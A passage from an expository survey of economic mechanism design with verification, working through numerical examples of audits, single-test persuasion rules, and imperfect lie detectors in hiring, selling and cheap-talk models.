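The favoured-agent rule depends on checking claims before awarding the prize. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) stresses the difference between checking before and after the award. A receiver who checks beforehand can leave a liar with nothing, but one who checks afterwards can usually take back only part of what the liar has enjoyed. For example, an employer who discovers after six months that a new hire lied can dismiss her, but she keeps six months' salary.

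Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, suppose that the receiver always learns the winner's true value afterwards, at no cost, and can then destroy a fraction k of her prize. Detection is certain and lying may still pay. A weak candidate who wins by claiming to be the best keeps 1 − k of the prize, so she stays honest only if

chance of winning for the weakest ≥ (1 − k) × chance of winning for the strongest

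At k = 0.75, the weakest candidate must have at least a quarter of the strongest candidate's chance. If the receiver ignores this and promises the prize to the highest claimant, weak candidates have almost no chance by being honest, so they claim the maximum and accept the penalty. Middling candidates then have to do the same, and eventually everyone does, which leaves the receiver choosing at random.

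For values uniform between 0 and 1 and k = 0.75, their formulas give a cutoff of 2/3. Candidates above the cutoff should all have the same chance of winning, exactly four times the chance of each candidate below it. The receiver can arrange this by shortlisting everyone who claims to be above the cutoff, adding each of the others with a small probability (about 7% if there are three candidates), and drawing the winner at random from the list. If the list is empty, he draws from all the candidates. His expected value is 2/3 with three candidates, and it stays there with ten, although full information would then give him 0.91. Further applicants don't help because each one lowers an honest weak candidate's chance of winning, and the receiver must lower the strongest candidates' chances in proportion to keep her honest.

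With fewer candidates, the person awarding the prize can sort them a little more. He accepts only claims between a floor and a ceiling and gives the prize to the candidate with the highest claim, breaking ties at random. The ceiling limits how much weak candidates can gain by exaggerating, and the floor gives them some chance of winning without exaggerating.

Li (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, the working-paper version of an article published in 2020, combines the two problems by assuming that checks cost money and penalties are limited. Li's condition for the audit rate is another form of the one at the start of this section. Suppose a weak candidate wins with probability 0.1 if she is honest and 0.3 if she claims to be stronger, and the penalty removes 80% of the prize. If the receiver doesn't inspect her false claim, she gains 0.3 − 0.1 =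 0.2. If the receiver does, her expected payoff is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is 0.04 less than she would get by being honest. To deter the lie, the receiver must therefore inspect at least 0.2/(0.2 + 0.04), or 83%, of the winners who make that claim.

The best rule depends on the number of candidates. With few candidates, it has a single threshold, as in the favoured-agent rule, and the strongest candidate above it wins. With more, Li adds an upper threshold. Candidates above it have equal chances of winning, and the receiver always inspects the winner. If no one is above it, the highest claimant between the thresholds wins and is inspected only some of the time. With many candidates, the two thresholds meet and the rule becomes the shortlist rule. When inspections are costlier, these changes happen at larger numbers of candidates, because the receiver lets more weak candidates compete on equal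 terms without inspection, which gives them less reason to exaggerate. Weaker penalties can raise or lower these numbers. They raise them by requiring more inspections, as if each inspection were costlier, but lower them by making exaggeration harder to deter at the top.

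## Can checking one part of a message reveal the rest?

In the tax and grant examples, the receiver learned everything he wanted to know from a single check, but often a check covers only part of that. An employer may have time for only one test when a job requires two skills, or for one phone call when a candidate lists two previous jobs. The candidate describes both, and the employer would like to draw conclusions about the one he doesn't check from the one he does.

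How much the checker can conclude from one test depends mainly on what the agent gains by looking better than she is. One well-chosen test can reveal everything if her pay rises steadily with how skilled the checker thinks she is, but usually not if she only has to reach a threshold.

Economists have three main models of this situation. In all of them, the check is perfectly accurate, and a lie hurts the sender only if it changes what the receiver does. A job candidate with a maths score x and a coding score y can illustrate two of the models. The employer initially believes that the scores are independent and that each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

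### One test and a yes-or-no decision

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Glazer and Rubinstein study an employer deciding whether to hire a candidate. Suppose he wants to hire her only if her scores, x and y, add up to at least 1, while she wants the job whatever her scores. He commits in advance to a rule for choosing the test and making the decision, aiming to make as few mistakes as possible. Rejecting a qualified candidate counts as much as hiring an unqualified one.

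If he ignores what she says, he can do no better than test maths and hire anyone who scores at least 1/2. He is then wrong a quarter of the time. But he can also let her choose the subject, and hire her if she scores at least z in it. A higher z lets in fewer unqualified candidates and turns away more qualified all-rounders. For z between 1/2 and 1, his chance of a mistake is

(1 − z)² + (2z − 1)²/2

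where the first term covers unqualified candidates with one score above z, and the second covers qualified candidates with both scores below it. The sum is lowest at z = 2/3, where it equals 1/9 + 1/18, or 1/6. The rule is crude. A candidate with 0.7 and 0.1 gets the job and one with 0.6 and 0.6 does not.

No rule does better, however, and the proof compares candidates three at a time. Suppose a qualified candidate scores 0.6 in both subjects, while one unqualified candidate scores 0.6 and 0.27 and another scores 0.27 and 0.6. Each unqualified candidate shares one score with the qualified one. When the qualified candidate sends the message that serves her best, the employer either rejects her, which is a mistake, or hires her after testing at most one subject. If he hires her, the unqualified candidate with the same score in that subject could have sent the same message and been hired too.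 The employer's chances of a mistake with these three candidates must therefore add up to at least 1, even if he picks the test at random. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, since the three candidates form an L on a chart of the two scores.

On that chart, the qualified candidates with both scores below 2/3 fill a triangle of area 1/18. Shifting this triangle left by a third, and separately down by a third, gives two triangles of unqualified candidates. Each point in the original triangle forms an L with its two shifted copies, so the employer's mistakes across the three triangles must total at least 1/18. Two more sets of three triangles fit on the chart without overlapping these, and each adds at least another 1/18. The minimum total is therefore 1/6, which the 2/3 rule achieves.

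### When a random test helps

In this example the employer gains nothing by choosing the test at random. Suppose he asked for both scores, tossed a coin to pick the subject and hired anyone whose claim passed the test. Every unqualified candidate could get an even chance of the job by telling the truth about one subject and lying about the other, and he would again be wrong a quarter of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that with two uniformly distributed scores, a fixed rule is best if a higher score never counts against a candidate and averaging the scores of two unqualified candidates never produces a qualified one.

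Choosing at random which component to check helps when a single component is uninformative on its own. Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of a judge who should release a suspect if two witnesses contradict each other, but who has time to investigate only one of them. Each testimony takes one of four values, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. The judge asks the defence lawyer what each witness said, then tosses a coin to decide which testimony to check. If the testimonies agree, the lawyer has to misdescribe one of them to claim a contradiction, and the judge catches him half the time. On average the judge errs in 2 of the 16 cases, compared with 3 under the best rule that doesn't randomise.

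It can also help with simple scores if there are more than two. Suppose a job requires at least two of three skills, and a candidate is equally likely to have or lack each one. Under the best fixed rule, the employer is wrong in a quarter of cases. If the candidate names two skills and the employer tests one of them at random, the employer is wrong in 3/16 of cases, because a candidate with only one skill now fails half the time.

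With two components and finitely many types, the receiver never needs more randomness than one toss of a fair coin. If a share d of senders should be accepted, he errs with probability d by rejecting everyone and with probability at most (1 − d)/2 by using the coin-toss rule. He can therefore always keep his probability of error to a third or less by choosing the better of the two.

Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, explains why asking a candidate for a description first is useful only if the test that follows is random and she can't predict it. If she could, she may as well bring the evidence with her. The L-principle always gives a valid lower bound on mistakes, but Sher found that the bound is sure to be exact only when the receiver can check all components but one.

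### What if the employer does not keep to his rule?

The 2/3 rule assumes that the employer commits to a testing policy, and it seems at first to need this assumption. Suppose candidates name their better subject. The employer then knows that anyone who says "maths" and expects to pass has at least 2/3 in it, so he would learn more from a coding test. Switching to coding could halve his mistakes among these candidates, but candidates who foresaw the switch would stop naming their better subject.

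Glazer and Rubinstein show that a richer message, in which the candidate states both scores, removes the temptation. Qualified candidates tell the truth, and unqualified ones spread their lies so that the employer has no reason to prefer one test to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein's proof covers problems with finitely many types, but the same construction works here. Suppose the employer hears "0.8 in maths and 0.4 in coding". Three kinds of candidate make this claim equally often: those for whom it is true, those with 0.8 and 0.07, and those with 0.13 and 0.4. Whichever subject he tests, he can catch only one kind of liar and will accept the other, so he will be wrong one time in three. He would be wrong just as often if he rejected the candidate without a test, so he may as well follow the rule, which has him test maths. The candidate with 0.13 and 0.4 always fails that test, but she would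 have failed whatever she said, so she has no reason to change her claim.

The optimal rule is therefore still an equilibrium when the receiver cannot commit to it. Sher extended this result to every yes-or-no persuasion problem with finitely many types and messages, including those in which the L-principle does not give the exact answer. In the inspection game, by contrast, the receiver did much worse without commitment. The results differ because testing here does not reduce the receiver's payoff, so he is willing to test even when he expects no benefit.

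### One test that reveals two scores

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, keep the single test but change what the candidate wants. Her pay is now proportional to the total skill, x + y, that the employer believes she has. The employer can choose how to test her but cannot set her pay as part of the rule. An interviewer who must write a truthful report for a manager is in the same position as this employer.

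If the employer always tests maths, he learns the candidate's maths score and nothing about her coding score. If he lets her choose the subject, he learns a little more, because she picks her better one. If she chooses maths and scores 0.6, he can infer that her coding score is between 0 and 0.6, so he estimates her total at 0.9.

He can learn both of her skill levels by letting her choose the *probability* of each test. He asks her to report the share of her total skill that is in maths, p = x/(x + y), and gives her the maths test with probability p and the coding test otherwise. A candidate with 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding should report 0.75. If she takes the maths test and scores 0.6, he divides 0.6 by 0.75 and gets a total of 0.8. If she takes the coding test and scores 0.2, he divides 0.2 by 0.25 and gets the same total.

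Now suppose that she reports some other share q, strictly between 0 and 1. With probability q she takes the maths test, and he estimates her total at x/q. With probability 1 − q she takes the coding test, and he estimates it at y/(1 − q). On average his estimate is

q × (x/q) + (1 − q) × (y/(1 − q)) = x + y

which is the truth. By reporting 0.5 instead of 0.75, the candidate in the example would look like a 1.2 after a maths test and a 0.4 after a coding test, and these average 0.8. A candidate who overstates her coding makes her maths score look more impressive, but she also makes a coding test more likely, and a poor coding score then lowers his estimate of both skills. (A report of exactly 0 or 1 is worse than the truth, because she gets no credit for the other subject.)

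Honesty only ties for best here, since every report between 0 and 1 gives the candidate the same average salary. But a lie turns a certain salary into a gamble, so a candidate who dislikes risk strictly prefers the truth. Carroll and Egorov prove more generally that a rule that achieves full learning still does so if we replace her payoff with any increasing concave function of it.

### The general condition

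With n skills, let a = (a₁, …, aₙ) be the candidate's type and V(a) her payoff if the employer believes that her type is a. A candidate with no skills gets zero, and more skill never lowers V. The employer asks for the whole type and tests skill i with probability pᵢ(b) when she claims to be b. If the test contradicts her claim, she gets zero. Honesty is then optimal if, for every true type a and every claim b,

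V(a) ≥ (sum of pᵢ(b) over the skills she describes correctly) × V(b)

The left side is her payoff from telling the truth. The right side is the payoff to the type she imitates, multiplied by her chance of passing the test. This condition is another form of the deterrence threshold G/(G + L) from the previous section, where G = V(b) − V(a) is her gain from a successful lie and L = V(a) is her loss if he catches her.

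When the payoff is a sum of separate parts, V(a) = v₁(a₁) + … + vₙ(aₙ), the right probabilities are each skill's share of the total:

pᵢ(a) = vᵢ(aᵢ) / V(a)

Suppose that maths is worth 30 to a candidate and coding 50. A claim to both is worth 80, and the employer tests maths with probability 3/8 and coding otherwise. A mathematician who cannot code but claims both passes 3/8 of the time, so she gets 30 on average, the same as if she were honest. A coder with no maths who claims both passes 5/8 of the time and gets 50 on average, which is also what honesty would get him. Any other probabilities would mean testing one of the skills less often, which would tempt the candidate who lacks it to lie.

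To use this rule, the employer needs to know V but not how common each type is. He also doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance. Once he has heard an honest claim, he expects to reach the same conclusion whichever skill he tests, so he is willing to follow the prescribed probabilities.

Other payoffs call for a more general condition. Write a|S for a candidate who matches a on the skills in a set S and has zero in all others. These candidates are the hardest to deter, because they have the least to lose by imitating a. Give each set S a weight λ(S) of zero or more, such that for every skill the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1. Carroll and Egorov prove that full learning is possible if and only if, for every type a and every such choice of weights,

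V(a) ≤ sum over all sets S of λ(S) × V(a|S)

With two skills, the condition reduces to V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(a₁, 0) + V(0, a₂). A candidate with both skills must not be worth more than two specialists, one in each skill, put together.

With three skills, comparing a candidate who has all of them with the specialists is not enough to show that one test can deter lying. Suppose that one skill is worth 1, two are still worth only 1, and all three are worth 2. Three specialists are together worth 3, which exceeds 2. But a candidate who has only two of the skills can claim the third, and to deter her the employer must test the missing skill with probability at least 1/2. Since any of the three skills could be the missing one, the probabilities must add up to at least 1.5, but with only one test they can't exceed 1. Giving each pair of skills a weight of 1/2 in the condition reveals the problem, because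 the right side is then 1.5, which is less than 2.

### Substitutes and complements

The simplest cases show why the shape of the payoff matters. Suppose a candidate claims a score of 1 in both skills, and compare her with the two specialists who might imitate her.

| Payoff depends on | Value of having both | Value of having one | How often he must test each skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the skills | 2 | 1 | At least 1/2 |
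| The better skill (max) | 1 | 1 | No minimum |
| The worse skill (min) | 1 | 0 | Always |

If only the better skill counts, the employer can always test whichever skill the candidate says is higher. She cannot fake the score that matters and has no reason to lie about the other. If only the worse skill counts, both specialists are worth nothing to the employer when they are honest. Being caught lying would leave them no worse off, so only certain detection will deter them. The employer would have to test maths every time to deter the coder and coding every time to deter the mathematician, but he can run only one test.

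In general, whether full learning is possible depends on how the skills combine. Skills are *substitutes* (a submodular payoff) when extra skill in one area adds less to the payoff of a candidate who is already strong in the other, and *complements* (a supermodular payoff) when it adds more. Full learning is always possible with substitutes and never with strict complements. A sum is the borderline case, which is why only one set of probabilities works for it. Multiplying the skills, as one might for a surgeon who needs both knowledge and a steady hand, makes them complements, so full learning is impossible.

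### How harshly must the employer treat a liar?

Under the general condition, a candidate whose claim fails the test gets a payoff of zero. In equilibrium her payoff depends only on what the employer believes, so he must conclude that she has no skills at all. Carroll and Egorov call these *punishment beliefs*. They are peculiar because a candidate who claims 3 in maths and turns out to have 2 has proved that she knows some maths, yet the employer believes that she knows none.

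Carroll and Egorov offer several explanations for this. The employer may slightly doubt the test. His firm may refuse to hire anyone it catches lying, just as an insurer may owe nothing on a policy once it has shown that one claim was false. Or the test may show only whether she has a particular score, such as 3, so a negative result would still allow for the worst possible score.

They then ask what happens when he must at least believe the test score he sees, even if it exposes a lie. Full learning remains possible with substitutes and impossible with strict complements, but the testing probabilities may have to change. Suppose that only the better skill counts and a candidate with 1 in each claims to have 1 in maths and 2 in coding. One rule that works with punishment beliefs tests each skill half the time. She gets 2 if he tests maths and nothing if he tests coding, so lying earns her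 1 on average, the same as telling the truth. If he must trust the test, she still gets 1 when he tests coding, so she averages 1.5 by lying. He can remove this gain by always testing coding. For substitutes in general, Carroll and Egorov prove that suitable probabilities exist, but they know of no simple formula for them.

For some payoffs that are neither substitutes nor complements throughout, trust makes full learning impossible. Let each skill be absent, low or high, with these payoffs:

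| | No coding | Low coding | High coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No maths** | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| **Low maths** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **High maths** | 5 | 6 | 9 |

With punishment beliefs, the employer can deter every lie about two skills by testing each skill half the time. A candidate with one low and one high skill who claims two high ones gets 9 half the time and nothing otherwise. Her average is 4.5, less than the 6 she gets by being honest. If the employer must trust the test, she still gets 4 when she fails, so lying gives her an average of 6.5, more than honesty does. Testing one skill more often would only make it easier to lie about the other.

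Punishment beliefs are also sensitive to small mistakes. A candidate who misjudges her ability and claims 3 when she has 2.99 gets nothing, and the employer's estimate is far from the truth. She avoids this by reporting only the share of her skill that lies in maths, because the employer then uses the test score to work out her total, and almost no score can contradict her report. If the candidate with 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding scores 0.59 on the maths test, the employer estimates her total at 0.787 instead of 0.8. The error is larger if he tests her weaker subject, since a coding score of 0.19 is multiplied by four and gives an estimate of 0.76.

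Reporting only proportions also gives the employer a reason to test when tests cost a little. An employer who has heard a full and honest description would learn nothing from the test, so he would rather save the fee, as in the inspection game. If he knows only the proportions, he still needs the test to find out how skilled she is overall. Carroll and Egorov extend this approach to any smooth payoff with substitutes, provided that extra skill always raises the payoff at a rate within fixed limits.

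They see something like it in interviews, where a candidate may offer to discuss any of several projects while nudging the interviewer towards one. They are more doubtful about exams. A professor could ask her students to report their relative strengths and then set each student a single random question, but one question is a noisy measure, and students may not know their strengths well enough.

### When the seller steers the inspection

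In Ball and Gao's model, a buyer makes a yes-or-no decision about a product and can inspect one of its N attributes. He cannot commit to a rule, and the seller's message can influence which attribute he inspects.

In a *top-k equilibrium*, the seller names the k best attributes, breaking ties at random. She does not rank them or tell the buyer whether they are good. He inspects one of the k at random and buys if it is good. She has no reason to lie, since naming a worse attribute could only lower her chance of passing the inspection.

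Suppose the product has two attributes, each independently good with probability 1/2. It is worth 1 to the buyer for each good attribute, and the price is 0.8. If the seller's message is uninformative, the buyer inspects either attribute. If that attribute is good, he expects the product to be worth 1.5 and buys it, and if it is bad, he expects 0.5 and does not. The chance of a sale is 1/2, and the buyer's expected gain is ½ × (1.5 − 0.8) = 0.35.

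If she names the better attribute, he finds it good unless both are bad, so the chance of a sale rises to 3/4. The products he buys are worth 4/3 on average, so his expected gain is ¾ × (4/3 − 0.8) = 0.40, and both sides benefit. He still does not know whether the other attribute is good, but full information would not raise his gain, because at this price he wants the product whenever at least one attribute is good, and that is exactly when he buys.

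This stops working at prices above 1, when he wants the product only if both attributes are good. He would rather inspect the attribute she did not name, because if the worse one is good, the better one must be too. The employer faced the same temptation when candidates named their better subject. A seller who expected this would claim that her better attribute was the worse one, so her message would become uninformative. At prices of 0.5 or less, she gains nothing from talking, because the buyer would buy whatever his inspection found, even without a message. Communication therefore helps her only at prices above 0.5 and up to 1.

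With more attributes, the seller faces a trade-off between selling more often and selling at a higher price. Ball and Gao illustrate this with a product that has four attributes. The number of good attributes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and each one again adds 1 to the product's value. Their formulas give the following values.

| What the seller reveals | Chance of a sale | Highest price at which this works |
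|---|---|---|
| The best attribute | 0.8 | 1.67 |
| The best two | 0.7 | 2.00 |
| The best three | 0.6 | 2.33 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 3.00 |

The more attributes the seller names, the less her selection makes the product look better than it is, and the more a good result is worth to the buyer. If she could also set the price before learning the quality, her best choice in this example would be to charge 3 and reveal nothing, for an expected revenue of 1.5, compared with at most 1.4 from naming two or three attributes.

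Ball and Gao also prove that in every equilibrium, at any price, a product with j − 1 good attributes must sell at least (j − 1)/j times as often as one with j. If a seller with three good attributes imitates a seller with four, the buyer can expose her only by inspecting the one attribute that differs, so she sells at least 3/4 as often, averaged over the possible cases. Inspecting only one attribute therefore limits how sharply the buyer can separate good products from slightly worse ones. Ball and Gao use this bound to show that if no top-k equilibrium improves on silence for the seller, no other equilibrium does either.

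### Why a bar prevents full learning

The three models differ in what they assume about the receiver's power and the sender's payoff.

| | Hiring above a bar | Pay that rises with skill | Sale at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the receiver commit? | Yes, but he does not need to | Yes, but he does not need to if pay is a sum | No |
| Worst outcome for a liar | No job | The pay of someone with no skill | No sale |
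| What an honest weak sender gets | Nothing | Pay for the skill she has | Nothing |

The results differ because the models differ in how much a sender can lose by lying. When pay rises with skill, a candidate with some skill has some pay to lose, and the employer can match the tests to that amount, whereas a candidate just below a hiring bar would get nothing by telling the truth. The size of the penalty does not explain the difference, because a liar gets zero at worst in every model. Commitment does not explain it either, since the best hiring rule can be achieved without it, as can full learning when pay is a sum.

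In Carroll and Egorov's terms, a hiring bar makes skills complements. A candidate with 0.6 in both subjects gets the job, a payoff of 1, while a specialist with 0.6 in one subject and zero in the other gets nothing. Full learning is impossible because 1 is more than the combined payoff of the two specialists, which is 0.

Suppose the employer nevertheless used the share rule to decide whom to hire, and took every report at face value. The candidate with 0.6 and 0.2 falls short of the bar, and an honest report of 0.75 would reveal this. If she reports 0.6 instead, she takes the maths test with probability 0.6, scores 0.6, and appears to have a total of exactly 1, so she gets the job 60% of the time. In the same way, any unqualified candidate can get the job with a probability equal to her better score. Over all candidates, the employer would be wrong a quarter of the time, no better than if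 he had ignored their reports, even though the same rule reveals everything about a candidate who wants a higher salary.

Ball and Gao remark that Carroll and Egorov's condition fails in their setting too, which is true whenever one good attribute is not worth the price. But at a price of 0.8 in the two-attribute example, one good attribute is enough to justify buying. The attributes are then substitutes, and the seller could describe both truthfully without losing a sale.

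When the receiver cannot learn everything, he can still look for the rule that leads to the fewest mistakes. For yes-or-no decisions with two components and finitely many types, Glazer and Rubinstein reduce this search to a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The L's supply the programme's constraints. Carroll and Egorov leave open how much the receiver can learn when the sender's payoff takes many values and her skills are complements.

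## Does an imperfect lie detector make senders more truthful?

A lie detector shows the receiver of a message only that a claim is false, whereas a maths test shows an employer the candidate's score. The detector might be an experienced interviewer, a fact-checking website or a classifier that reads an AI model's answers. In most of the models below, the sender pays no fine for a flagged lie, so a flag hurts her only by changing what the receiver believes.

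Economists disagree about whether an imperfect lie detector reduces lying. In one model, a detector that misses 95% of lies can keep every seller honest, but in another, the seller lies more when the detector improves. In this section, p is the probability that the detector flags a false claim, and the detector never flags a true claim unless stated otherwise.

### Full honesty with a weak detector

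Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, adds a detector to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the seller wants an order that exceeds the quality by her bias b. Suppose that b = 0.1 and that the shopkeeper believes every claim that passes the detector. If the detector flags a claim, he orders nothing when the claim is 0.5 or more, and the maximum of 1 when it is lower.

A seller whose product has quality 0.5 would like an order of 0.6. If she claims 0.6, she gets that order with probability 1 − p and no order with probability p, so her expected loss is 0.36p. Honesty costs her 0.01, which means that this lie stops paying once p reaches about 0.028. Some other lies are more tempting. If the shopkeeper orders m when a claim passes and y when the detector flags it, the seller with the most to gain is the one whose favourite order equals the average of the two, (1 − p)m + py. Her expected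 loss is

p(1 − p)(y − m)²

The shopkeeper's rule keeps y and m at least 0.5 apart, so nobody lies if p(1 − p)/4 is at least b². With b = 0.1, this holds for any p between 0.042 and 0.958. He can raise the upper limit to 0.984 by moving the dividing line from claims of 0.5 to claims of 0.2.

The upper limit exists because a seller can lie to trip the detector. Suppose that p is 0.99 and a seller with quality 0.89 claims 0.1. The detector almost certainly flags her, and the shopkeeper orders 1, which is close to her favourite order of 0.99. He can't prevent this by ordering nothing after every flag, because the seller of a worthless product would then claim 0.1. She would get the order she wants if the lie passed, and nothing, just as if she had been honest, if it failed. Only a perfect detector removes this problem. The best outcome available to the shopkeeper can therefore get worse as the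 detector improves.

Vague claims solve the problem differently. A seller with quality 0.3 can say "between 0.3 and 0.95", and the shopkeeper assumes the lower figure, as Grossman's buyer did with the box of apples. A seller with quality 0.89 who makes the same claim is telling the truth, so the detector doesn't flag her and she gets a small order. Balbuzanov shows that with vague claims, full honesty is possible at every p above the same lower limit.

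I would not read this as a prediction that weak detectors produce honest sellers.

In the honest equilibrium, the shopkeeper must believe that a seller caught claiming 0.6 has a worthless product, although a far more natural guess is that the product is worth 0.5 and the seller exaggerated slightly. Bayes' rule allows this belief because nobody lies in equilibrium, so the detector never flags a claim. Balbuzanov shows that the honest equilibrium passes one demanding test, in which no group of sellers can gain by credibly announcing a new way of talking. But the cheap-talk equilibria also exist for any p below 1, so the detector allows full honesty without guaranteeing it. Full honesty also requires a bias of no more than 0.25, the point at which ordinary cheap talk stops conveying anything in the uniform case.

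### When every seller wants the highest price

Now suppose the seller wants the highest possible price, whatever the quality. If her product is worthless, she gets nothing by being honest, so she loses nothing if she is flagged. By the deterrence condition, only certain detection would stop her from lying, so an imperfect detector cannot make the seller fully honest.

Dziuda and Salas (2018), in *Communication with Detectable Deceit*, found that in this case sellers below one cutoff lie and claim to be above a second, higher cutoff, while everyone else tells the truth. This description of their equilibrium comes from Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*.

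The cutoffs at p = 1/2 are 0.4 and 0.6 if quality is uniform, the buyer pays the quality he expects and the seller cares about her average price. Liars spread their claims over the range above 0.6 so that the buyer pays 0.6 for any of these claims that passes. When the detector flags a claim, he knows that the seller's quality is below 0.4 and pays 0.2. A liar therefore gets 0.4 on average. A seller with quality 0.5 gets 0.5 by telling the truth, so she has no reason to lie. A seller with quality 0.9 gets only 0.6 for her honest claim, but that is still more than the 0.4 she would get by lying.

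Sellers with the best products thus get less than their products are worth because sellers with the worst products lie, and only the sellers in the middle get exactly what their products are worth. For other detection probabilities p, the share of liars is 2(1 − p)/(4 − 3p), which falls as detection improves, though slowly at first. It is 47% at p = 0.2, 40% at p = 0.5 and 25% at p = 0.8.

### When the buyer has to pay for the detector

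In Sadakane and Tam's model, the buyer decides after each claim whether to pay for a check, and he cannot commit to a checking policy. If no sellers lied, he would have no reason to check, so some must lie in any equilibrium where the detector helps him, as in the inspection game.

In one worked example, quality is uniformly distributed and the checking cost is 25/288, or about 0.087. Sellers in the top half of the quality range say "at least 1/2", and so do the liars in the bottom quarter. Sellers with quality between 1/4 and 1/2 truthfully report that range.

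| Claim and result | Buyer's estimate of quality |
|---|---|
| "At least 1/2", checked and true | 0.750 |
| "At least 1/2", unchecked | 0.542 |
| "At least 1/2", checked and false | 0.125 |
| "Between 1/4 and 1/2", never checked | 0.375 |

If the seller cares about the average estimate, the buyer must check 40% of the high claims. A liar then gets 0.6 × 0.542 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.375, the same as from the modest claim. The buyer is willing to check some high claims and not others because the expected benefit of a check equals its cost.

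He therefore gains nothing from the checks themselves. He gains because the threat of a check keeps the sellers in the second quarter out of the top group. In this example, his expected loss falls only from 0.083 to 0.078. Still, having the option to check makes him better off, even though a single check costs more than his whole expected loss from knowing nothing.

The buyer can do better than in this example. In his best equilibrium when quality is uniformly distributed, the highest-quality sellers state their exact quality, the lowest-quality sellers mimic them, and the buyer checks these precise claims at random. The middle group again makes one vague claim that he never checks. Keeping precise claims from this group honest would require checks, and its members differ too little in quality to justify the expense. More generally, a useful equilibrium exists only if a check costs less than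 1/4 and average quality is below ½ + √(¼ − c), where c is the cost of a check. At c = 0.09 the limit is 0.9. If the buyer initially expects a higher average than that, too few high claims would be lies for checking to be worthwhile.

Sadakane and Tam also compare the lie detector with an inspection that reveals the true quality for the same fee, and they find that the buyer does better with the detector. Suppose that a seller with quality 0.3 makes the high claim. Under inspection, she would get 0.3 if caught and 0.542 otherwise, or 0.445 on average, which is more than the 0.375 she gets from the modest claim. Because a caught liar still gets her true quality, every seller makes the high claim. With the detector, the buyer groups a caught liar with the worst sellers, which deters this seller from lying.

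### When the seller chooses her policy in advance

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about lying. In their model, the seller commits to a reporting policy, such as a fixed grading procedure, before she learns the quality. Economists call this setting *Bayesian persuasion*, after a 2011 article by Kamenica and Gentzkow.

Suppose 30 products in 100 are good and the rest are bad. The buyer buys a product if he believes it is good with probability at least 1/2. The seller always wants a sale. Without a detector, her best policy is to call all the good products and 30 of the 70 bad ones good. A product she calls good then has a 1/2 chance of being good, so the buyer buys all 60, compared with 30 under an honest policy.

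A detector with p = 0.25 would expose some of the 30 lies if the seller kept her policy, so more than half of the claims that passed would be true. She can therefore lie more. If she calls 40 bad products good, the detector flags 10 and 30 get through, so the buyer again faces even odds. Her lying rate in the bad state rises from 3/7 to 4/7, and nobody's payoff changes.

In general, let λ be the share of bad products that she calls good. The buyer is indifferent when undetected lies are as common as good products:

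0.7 × λ × (1 − p) = 0.3, or λ = 3 / [7(1 − p)]

She can keep compensating this way until λ reaches 1, at p = 4/7 (about 57%). Beyond that, she has no more bad products to lie about, and the detector starts to help the buyer.

| Detection probability | Bad products called good, out of 70 | Flagged | Products sold, out of 100 | Buyer's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 70% |
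| 0.25 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 70% |
| 4/7 | 70 | 40 | 60 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 83.3% |

A buyer who never bought anything would also be right 70% of the time, so in the first three rows both the seller's advice and the detector are worthless to him. He should not pay for any improvement that leaves p below 4/7. For a prior belief μ and cutoff t, this threshold is 1 − μ(1 − t)/[t(1 − μ)]. It falls to 0.18 if 45 products in 100 are good and rises to 0.89 if only 10 are, so more sceptical buyers need more accurate detectors.

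Above the threshold, the seller lies about some of her good products. At p = 0.8, she calls more than half of them bad. The detector flags most of these claims, which proves to the buyer that the products are good, so he buys them. Enough of the claims pass unflagged that he also buys after an unflagged "bad". The seller can therefore sell a few of her bad products by truthfully calling them bad. Her sales rise to 46.7, compared with 44 if she called every product good.

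The result for weak detectors still holds if the detector wrongly flags a small share of true claims. The seller's sales fall by that share, and the buyer is still no better off. The assumption that the seller has only two possible messages and the product only two possible qualities matters more. Min and Ederer prove that with three or more qualities, the detector never changes anyone's payoff, however accurate it is. The same is true with two qualities if the seller can also say "good or bad", which is never false.

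### When bigger lies cost more

Being caught does not in itself bother any of these sellers, but in Kartik's model lying directly lowers the sender's payoff. Let the expected penalty from a random audit be k times the square of the lie's size, and let b again be 0.1.

The penalty stops the escalation that rules out exact claims in cheap talk. A seller gains 2b per unit from slightly raising the shopkeeper's estimate, but one who already exaggerates by z loses 2kz per unit from exaggerating slightly more. The two balance at z = b/k. With k = 1, most sellers exaggerate by very nearly 0.1, and the shopkeeper subtracts it. Sellers near the bottom exaggerate less, and those above about 0.86 all claim 1, the highest possible value. With k = 4, the exaggeration shrinks to 0.025, and only sellers above about 0.96 all claim 1.

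Almost every claim in this equilibrium is false, but the shopkeeper still learns nearly everything. At k = 1 his expected loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 under the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The seller pays penalties for exaggerations that don't fool him.

A penalty can also make claims more literally true but less informative. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, study a sender whose official language is inaccurate, as when a candidate's grades misstate her ability. A heavy penalty for departing from the literal truth makes her repeat the grades, including their errors. A penalty for leaving the receiver with a wrong belief makes her correct for those errors. It also makes her exaggerate more, but the receiver can predict the exaggeration and subtract it. These results concern equilibria in which claims and beliefs are linear and claims have no upper limit,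 so Kartik's bunching at the top does not arise.

### When a whole audience can check

In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) study a firm that commits to a public test of its product and pays more for a more informative test. Each member of the audience sees the result and can then pay to learn the truth. Checking costs are spread evenly across the audience, from zero to some maximum, and a wrong decision costs 1.

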